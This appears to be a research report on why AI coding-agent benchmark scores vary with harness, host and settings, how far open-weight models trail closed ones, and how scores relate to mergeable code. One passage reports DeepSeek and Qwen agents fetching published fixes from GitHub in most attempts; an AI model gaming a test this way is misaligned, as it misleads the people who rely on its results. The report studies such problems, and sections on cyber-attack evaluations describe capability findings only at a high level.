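| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last in every harness, but the order in between changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent, where it scored 14 points lower. Its result in each harness hardly changed between repeated runs. On 445 easier tasks, though, its scores in the two harnesses were less than two points apart, so the harness's effect depended on the tasks.

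A single run can also suggest a harness effect that isn't there. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first scores on the easier tasks were within 0.2 points of each other in all three harnesses. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that largely disappeared when Liu and Han combined the runs. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 18 of 47 game-development tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, but only ten of them were the same tasks. Without repeated runs, it's impossible to tell how many of those differences the harness caused.

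Other studies have found larger effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. The stronger GPT-6 Sol had a smaller gap, 39% to 32%. This fits Epoch AI's view that weaker models depend more on the harness, perhaps because they are worse at working around missing tools or confusing instructions.

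The harness appeared to matter almost as much as the model in Claw-SWE-Bench, a study described in *Doc2Harness* (2026). Scores varied by 27.4 points across harnesses and 29.4 across models. But Liu and Han point out that one harness scored 19.1% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% with a full connection. The spread across harnesses therefore partly reflects how well the researchers connected each one.

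On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* likewise estimated that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. But switching between two well-made harnesses may not help as much as switching models. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the research institute imec found little difference in success among the more popular coding harnesses, although the cost of a solved task could double from $0.35 to $0.70.

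Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses, with 30 attempts in each. The model passed 20 of 30 in OpenAI's Codex, 17 in Moonshot's own Kimi Code and 15 in OpenCode. The five-pass gap between the best and worst configurations could easily be luck, and Runta ran the test on its own commercial platform. Still, the results give no sign that Kimi K3 needs Moonshot's harness to do well.

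Costs differ because harnesses send different amounts of text at each step and lead models to take different numbers of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, and Claude Code brought no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost of an attempt differed by less than 10% across the three harnesses. A heavier harness doesn't always cost more. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more tokens in the very light mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code because it took 141 steps instead of 104.

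### A common harness or the best one for each model

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness to see which does better with the same tools and instructions, or run each in the harness that suits it best to see what a customer could get from the strongest product available. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the most that the best systems can do.

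The SWE-bench team took the common-harness approach in February 2026. It ran the leading models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent with the same system prompt, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reproduced the ten best scores:

| Model | Type | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 75.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | 75.8% |
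| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 75.6% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 72.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 70.0% |

Vals AI's runs of the same benchmark rank the models differently from the SWE-bench team's. Vals AI had Claude Opus 4.6 four points ahead of MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.2 more than four points ahead of GLM-5. In the SWE-bench team's runs, MiniMax M2.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2. The four open-weight models kept the same order in both. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which scores on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten repeated runs of one model in one harness, so neither order is certain.

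The same harness can fit one model better than another. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in three settings: Anthropic's Claude Code for every model, each company's own harness, and OpenCode for every model. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5's was 0.019 higher. Using Claude Code for all three models therefore changed the gaps between their scores but not their order, which was the same in every setting.

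Companies can also train a model to work in a particular harness. Liu and Han mention a study in which models trained on records of one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. Such a model would look weak in a common harness, although it might work very well in the product it was made for.

However, a company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Arjmandi ran 80 private tasks in each company's harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Both differences are well within what chance could produce. Anthropic's harness may have helped on programming-contest problems and hurt on repository tasks, but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results.

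Testing every model in its best harness has a different weakness, because evaluators may spend much more time adapting a harness to one model than to another. The extra work can raise the score without improving the model. Some rankings, such as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, avoid the choice by scoring each combination of model and harness separately. For a company that has already chosen a harness, the results for that harness are more useful than either kind of model ranking.

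### Different hosts for the same weights

Several companies may host the same open-weight model and get different results from it.

One reason is that a host can round each weight to fewer digits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the model's calculations. Hosts may also use the wrong chat template, the pattern of markers that mark whether text came from the user, a tool or the model itself.

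Agents depend on a third piece of software, which recognises when a model's output contains a tool call. If the host misreads the call, the harness may treat it as ordinary text and never run the command to build CompCert. Willison notes that developers tend to publish weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to convert them. He adds that tool calls are particularly easy to get wrong.

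Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through many hosts on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. It averaged four runs for each host and kept everything else the same. Every model's scores varied by host. The comparison for GLM-4.6 covered 15 hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Some hosts rejected requests because there were too many, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon's hosting service, reached through OpenRouter, never received the reasoning setting for GPT-OSS 120B, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the host still failed after three retries, so the scores partly measure the host's reliability. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone.

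GPQA needs only one answer per question, but an agent may call the host a hundred times in a single task, so small faults can add up. If 1% of calls fail and a single failure ruins the attempt, the chance of completing 100 calls is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real agents usually do better because harnesses retry and models can recover from some errors.

The interface between the harness and the host can also change an agent's score. Epoch AI cites MiniMax's report of a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between MiniMax's own interface and a standard one that most hosts support. The problem is not limited to open-weight models, since OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

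Epoch AI also found that hosts were worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix bugs like these over time, so rankings published in an open-weight model's first week may underestimate how well it works a month later.

The developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform. But evaluators with private tasks may prefer outside hosts, which often make stronger promises about data. *How far behind are open models* suggests that using outside hosts could make open-weight models look further behind closed ones than they are. HarnessTax also used an outside host, Fireworks AI, for Kimi K3, so its results for that model may not hold on every other service.

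### Reasoning effort and limits on an attempt

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and users can often choose how much effort a model puts in. The default depends on the product. On 10 October 2026, it was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026). An evaluator who kept both defaults would be comparing the models at different effort settings. Setting both to "high" doesn't fully solve this, because each company decides what "high" means.

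The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The rises are only one or two tasks, so they could be due to chance.

More reasoning uses more tokens, so a fixed token limit can cause a model to fail a task it would otherwise solve. Suppose two models would each solve 80 of 100 tasks with no limit. Model A never needs more than a million tokens per task, but model B needs more than that on 20 of the tasks it can solve. With a million-token cap, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. The scores fairly reflect what each model can do with that budget, but B could solve the other 20 tasks with more tokens.

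Something similar happened with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 70% of Liu and Han's 445 easier tasks in OpenCode and 78% to 79% in the other two harnesses. Each harness limits the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation that the limit lowered the model's score in OpenCode, although a gain of this size could still be chance.

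Hosts can also limit the number of tokens. GPT-OSS 120B sometimes needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI had to exclude hosts that did not allow that many.

Whether a cap is fair also depends on whether it limits tokens or dollars. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter, a dollar bought about 540,000 tokens from closed models and 4.3 million from open ones. A verbose open-weight model could therefore lose to a closed model when both have the same token budget but win when both have the same dollar budget.

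When a benchmark has a time limit, the score depends partly on the speed of the host. An open-weight model on slow hardware may run out of time on a task that it would finish on faster hardware. The effect of a step limit depends on the harness. On a typical hard task, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have exceeded a 120-step limit in mini-SWE-agent but not in Claude Code.

### Faults in the tests themselves

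If a benchmark is faulty, its scores can be misleading even when the setup is carefully chosen. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is used to check whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test and whether a pass shows that the agent succeeded. They found that tau-bench accepted empty answers on tasks where the right outcome was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

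In a later audit, Buchanan and colleagues found 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them moved individual agents by up to three places in the ranking, about as far as changing the harness moved the models in the middle of Liu and Han's table.

Internet access is another weakness, because it may let an agent look up the answer. When Liu and Han first ran SWE-bench Verified with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Artificial Analysis instead scores passes that break its integrity rules as zero in its coding index.

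Evaluators sometimes leave tasks out because the containers don't work. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its reported score would be 70%. On the full set, it could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved. Three of the ten scores in the SWE-bench team's February table fall within that range.

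## How far behind are open-weight models, and why do the estimates differ?

In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between the best closed models reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. If an open-weight model from July matches the best closed model of January, its lag is six months.

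Four organisations published estimates of the gap between May and August. Epoch AI (2026) compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models on cybersecurity for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues, at the research company SemiAnalysis, measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with particular closed ones.

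| Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 29 May | The best available on each day | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months behind |
| CAISI | 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months behind |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks and longer simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 21 August | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | Four agentic benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months to catch up |

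### Epoch AI's four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply results on it rise with capability (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It then finds the score for each model that best predicts that model's results. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted the days since the best model of the time was last not significantly better.

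The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows why the two rules give different estimates. It came out on 20 April and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out. But the plausible range for its score was 148.4 to 159.3, so the lenient rule could count it as level with much newer models.

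An average over every day also counts the wait between releases. An open-weight model that is four months behind when it comes out will be five months behind a month later if nothing better replaces it. An estimate made on release day leaves out this wait.

Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models seem to do worse on private benchmarks, which its index mostly lacks, and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

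### CAISI's eight months

CAISI compared American with Chinese models, but its tests also compared closed with open-weight models, because the leading American models were closed and DeepSeek V4 Pro was open-weight. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the GPQA Diamond science exam to check for mistakes. It gave all models the same agent program and token budgets.

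CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

To combine its results, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who answers hard questions correctly probably has more ability than one who answers only easy ones, and a question that few good students can answer is probably hard. The method estimates both things together, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula for the chance that a model solves a task is:

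P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The formula can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ

A model's log odds of solving a task are θ − δ, where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the second model. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so their log odds differ by θ₁ − θ₂, however hard the task is.

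CAISI gave its five fields equal weight and put the capability estimates on a scale like Arena's, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has odds of about 14 to 1 of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Each estimate has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true odds could plausibly be between 11 to 1 and 18 to 1.

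The same factor of 14 produces very different gaps in percentage points, depending on how hard the task is.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Easy tests hide most of the difference between the two models. Both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of problems from a school mathematics competition, but this doesn't show they are equally good at mathematics.

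Mixing easy and hard tasks also hides the gap. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like the table's first row and half like its last, DeepSeek V4 Pro would score about 46% and GPT-5.5 about 56%. Based on those totals, GPT-5.5's odds of success would appear only 1.5 times as good, even though they are 14 times as good on each task. This helps explain why the two models' actual scores are closer than one might expect from "14 to 1".

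The formula also relies on a single number to describe a model's capability in every field. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96–97% of the problems in the three mathematics tests, but only 46% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The estimated lag therefore depends on the mix of fields tested.

### A private coding test

CAISI's software results seem to support the claim that open-weight models do worse on private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 34 points behind on CAISI's private test, PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

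CAISI published results for more models in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The table combines the two sets.

| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75% | 42% | 34 |
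| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, has almost the same scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had raised its public score through special tuning, we would expect its model to do worse on PortBench than a closed model with a similar public score. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better, and so did GLM-5.2.

PortBench may be harder. These seven models' scores span 17 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and 39 on the private PortBench, so the public test may be too easy to show how far ahead the strongest models are. But strong models can also drop sharply. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench.

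Large gaps also appear on public tests when the tasks are hard enough. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of difficult cybersecurity puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%.

CAISI's results are consistent with special tuning of the open-weight models for public coding tests, but they could also have arisen without it. The comparison relies on one small closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI could have tuned for those tests too. The margins of error on the open-weight models' PortBench scores, about five points, could hide a modest difference.

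*How far behind are open models* provides better evidence of a difference between public and private tests, putting the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. For each benchmark, it chose several score levels and compared when an open and a closed model first reached them. This avoids comparing percentage points on easy tests with those on hard ones. But private benchmarks may also contain longer or less familiar tasks, on which open-weight models could be further behind even if nobody had tuned them to the public tests.

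### Secrecy, test choice and national interest

CAISI's May estimate quickly met objections. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a discussion started by enraged_camel, a commenter called ollin suggested two explanations for the results. DeepSeek might have tuned its model to public tests, or American models might do best "on benchmarks that only the US government can run". Ollin favoured the first but warned that an evaluator can bias a comparison by overlooking setup problems that affect only certain models.

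Secrecy protects PortBench from contamination, but people outside CAISI might not know if the test had faults like those OpenAI found in public coding benchmarks. In May, CAISI planned to publish a detailed description of the test, which would help but would not let others rerun it. The commenter also counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI's July report lists it as public.

CAISI also has an institutional stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the state of international competition. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A Chinese agency with a similar mandate might choose different tests and reach a different conclusion.

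CAISI replied in the May evaluation that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked favourable tests after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that the chosen fields are the right ones or that answers are marked correctly on PortBench.

Some of CAISI's other results and methods are evidence against a simple bias toward American models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and performance, on five of seven benchmarks. It used Z.ai's own instructions when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without them. It also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, which agrees with the British institute's result on short tasks.

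The July report also gives a shorter overall lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be similar to GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of about six months. But CAISI had also changed its tests, dropping ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of its weakest results, and adding a cyber benchmark. The fall from eight months to six could come from a better model, different tests, or both.

### Short and long cyber tasks

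The British estimate covers only cybersecurity. Governments have a particular reason to measure the lag there, because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have an open-weight model with the same abilities as current closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block misuse, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

AISI used 70 short security tasks, which required anywhere from little experience to more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

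The lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

Clark connected this difference to the idea that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI was more cautious, considering the longer lag weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

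AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them. All models had the same token limit, but a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrower range in 2026 doesn't mean open-weight models will soon match the newest closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached their level.

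### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 arrived soon afterwards. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
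| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, control over the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on this benchmark in CAISI's separate July report instead of 24%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

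The two institutes called the assessment preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while the models they compared it with had results from more kinds of task. The institutes also turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference if those safeguards blocked a request.

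Kimi K3's one complete run shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network without human help once someone has given it access. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### SemiAnalysis and the three eras

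Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match a particular closed model, rather than how far they trailed the best closed models at a given moment. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and used different benchmarks for each, because older tests become too easy to separate new models and newer tests are too hard for old ones.

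Within each era, they scored models relative to the best result, which they set to 100, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. They ran most of the tests themselves. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it after 8.5 months. The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

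The researchers concluded that the time open-weight models need to catch up has halved with each era. That result depends on which closed model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their agentic tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. That is about 70% of the previous era's 8.5 months, rather than half. With only three eras, and starting points that the researchers admit are subjective, the trend is too uncertain to project into the next era.

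Measuring how long open models take to match the first model of an era also ignores later closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, but three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which became the best closed model.

SemiAnalysis's pairing of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 is more convincing because CAISI reached almost the same result with different tests. SemiAnalysis used tasks in terminals, web research, banking customer service and software, while CAISI's suite included science exams, mathematics and cybersecurity. Both put GLM-5.2 roughly six months behind.

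Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic tests, so by that measure it would not lag behind that model. Yet SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attributed the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks since 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew from three months to four. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. These findings can all be right, because they cover different skills and start from different dates.

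### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag can depend on the field being tested, even for one model. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. With a preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The second estimate included FrontierMath, on which Kimi K3 did much worse.

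Commentators drew different conclusions from Kimi K3's release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* judged that the model had cut open-weight models' lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But thezvi's *On Kimi K3* noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index exactly matched the earlier trend for Chinese models.

Later in the year, the estimated lag in single fields was longer than Epoch AI's four-month average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September lag of about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. In October, GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. That is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the figures don't show that the cyber lag grew over the summer.

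The gap tends to widen on longer tasks, as AISI's simulated networks suggest, and it may also widen on tasks with less guidance. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-image analysis tasks, with and without a protocol explaining how to do the work. On a scale from zero to one, removing the protocol lowered the average score by 0.09 for closed models and by 0.38 for open-weight models. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 0.149 to 0.291.

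This result is weak evidence about the largest open-weight models, because the best open-weight models in the study came from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5 series. The closed models also scored close to perfect when they had the protocol, which left little room for a larger lead. If we treat the scores as chances of success and compare odds, the best closed model's advantage falls from about 30:1 to 10:1. But small score differences near a perfect score change the odds a lot, and these scores include partial credit, so neither raw scores nor odds are clearly the right comparison.

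Whether a test is public also affects the estimated gap, but new or private tests often differ from old public ones in other ways. *BioStudyBench* (2026) used 25 tasks from biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training data ended. When given data and tools, closed models averaged 89% and open-weight models 70%. The gap between the best model of each type was smaller, at 13 points, and the open-weight GLM 5.3 beat the closed GPT-6 Luna. The test has no older version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the tasks being new.

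Much of the apparent conflict between Epoch AI and CAISI comes from the choice between measuring the gap in points and in months. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight index points, which it described as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best model in its table, so the two organisations found gaps of roughly the same size. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, which fits CAISI's figure. Epoch AI's estimate in months is shorter because it uses a lenient rule for when a model has caught up.

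When a company releases a much better closed model, the gap in points can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In a test of how many issues models could find, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 51.5% for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model. The next-best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%, so GPT-6 Astra widened the gap from less than three points to about 26. The lag in months did not change on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, because that lag depends on when closed models first reached GLM-5.3's level.

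For defenders, the most important estimate is how long open-weight models will take to close today's gap, which can differ from their current lag. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July, but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months from Claude Mythos Preview's launch in April to match its score. The projection assumes that past rates of improvement continue, and its 90% range is about nine to 14 months. A government that used the five-month lag as its forecast could therefore expect open-weight models to match Mythos Preview much sooner than they do.

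## Do higher scores mean more useful work?

Models with much higher scores usually do more useful work, but the scores overstate how much of that work people can use without changes. In a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed a benchmark's tests. There is little direct evidence about open-weight models, because the most careful studies of real work have mostly tested closed ones.

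### Code that maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change, or pull request (PR), into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The five models that wrote the solutions were all closed: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

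The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Some rejections must therefore reflect personal taste or changed standards, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%.

On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have merged their code on about 21%. Dividing the second figure by 68% raises it to about 31%. METR put the remaining gap at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

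Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

The gap also differed between models. METR estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before each model's chance of success fell to 50%.

| Model | Passing the tests | Satisfying a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
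| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The best model stayed first, but GPT-5 fell from second place to a tie with the oldest model. METR found GPT-5's code quality much weaker than the Anthropic models'. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks. Still, they are a reason not to apply the same reduction to every model's test score, so Kimi K3's score and these five results aren't enough to work out its merge rate.

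METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found a valid solution for only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct code, so METR's small, non-random check may have missed some valid solutions, which would make the true gap a little narrower.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. A company that reviews its agents' code and sends it back for changes should find them more useful than these merge rates suggest.

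### The length of task an agent can handle

METR's main way of comparing agents is the same 50% measure, called a time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes.

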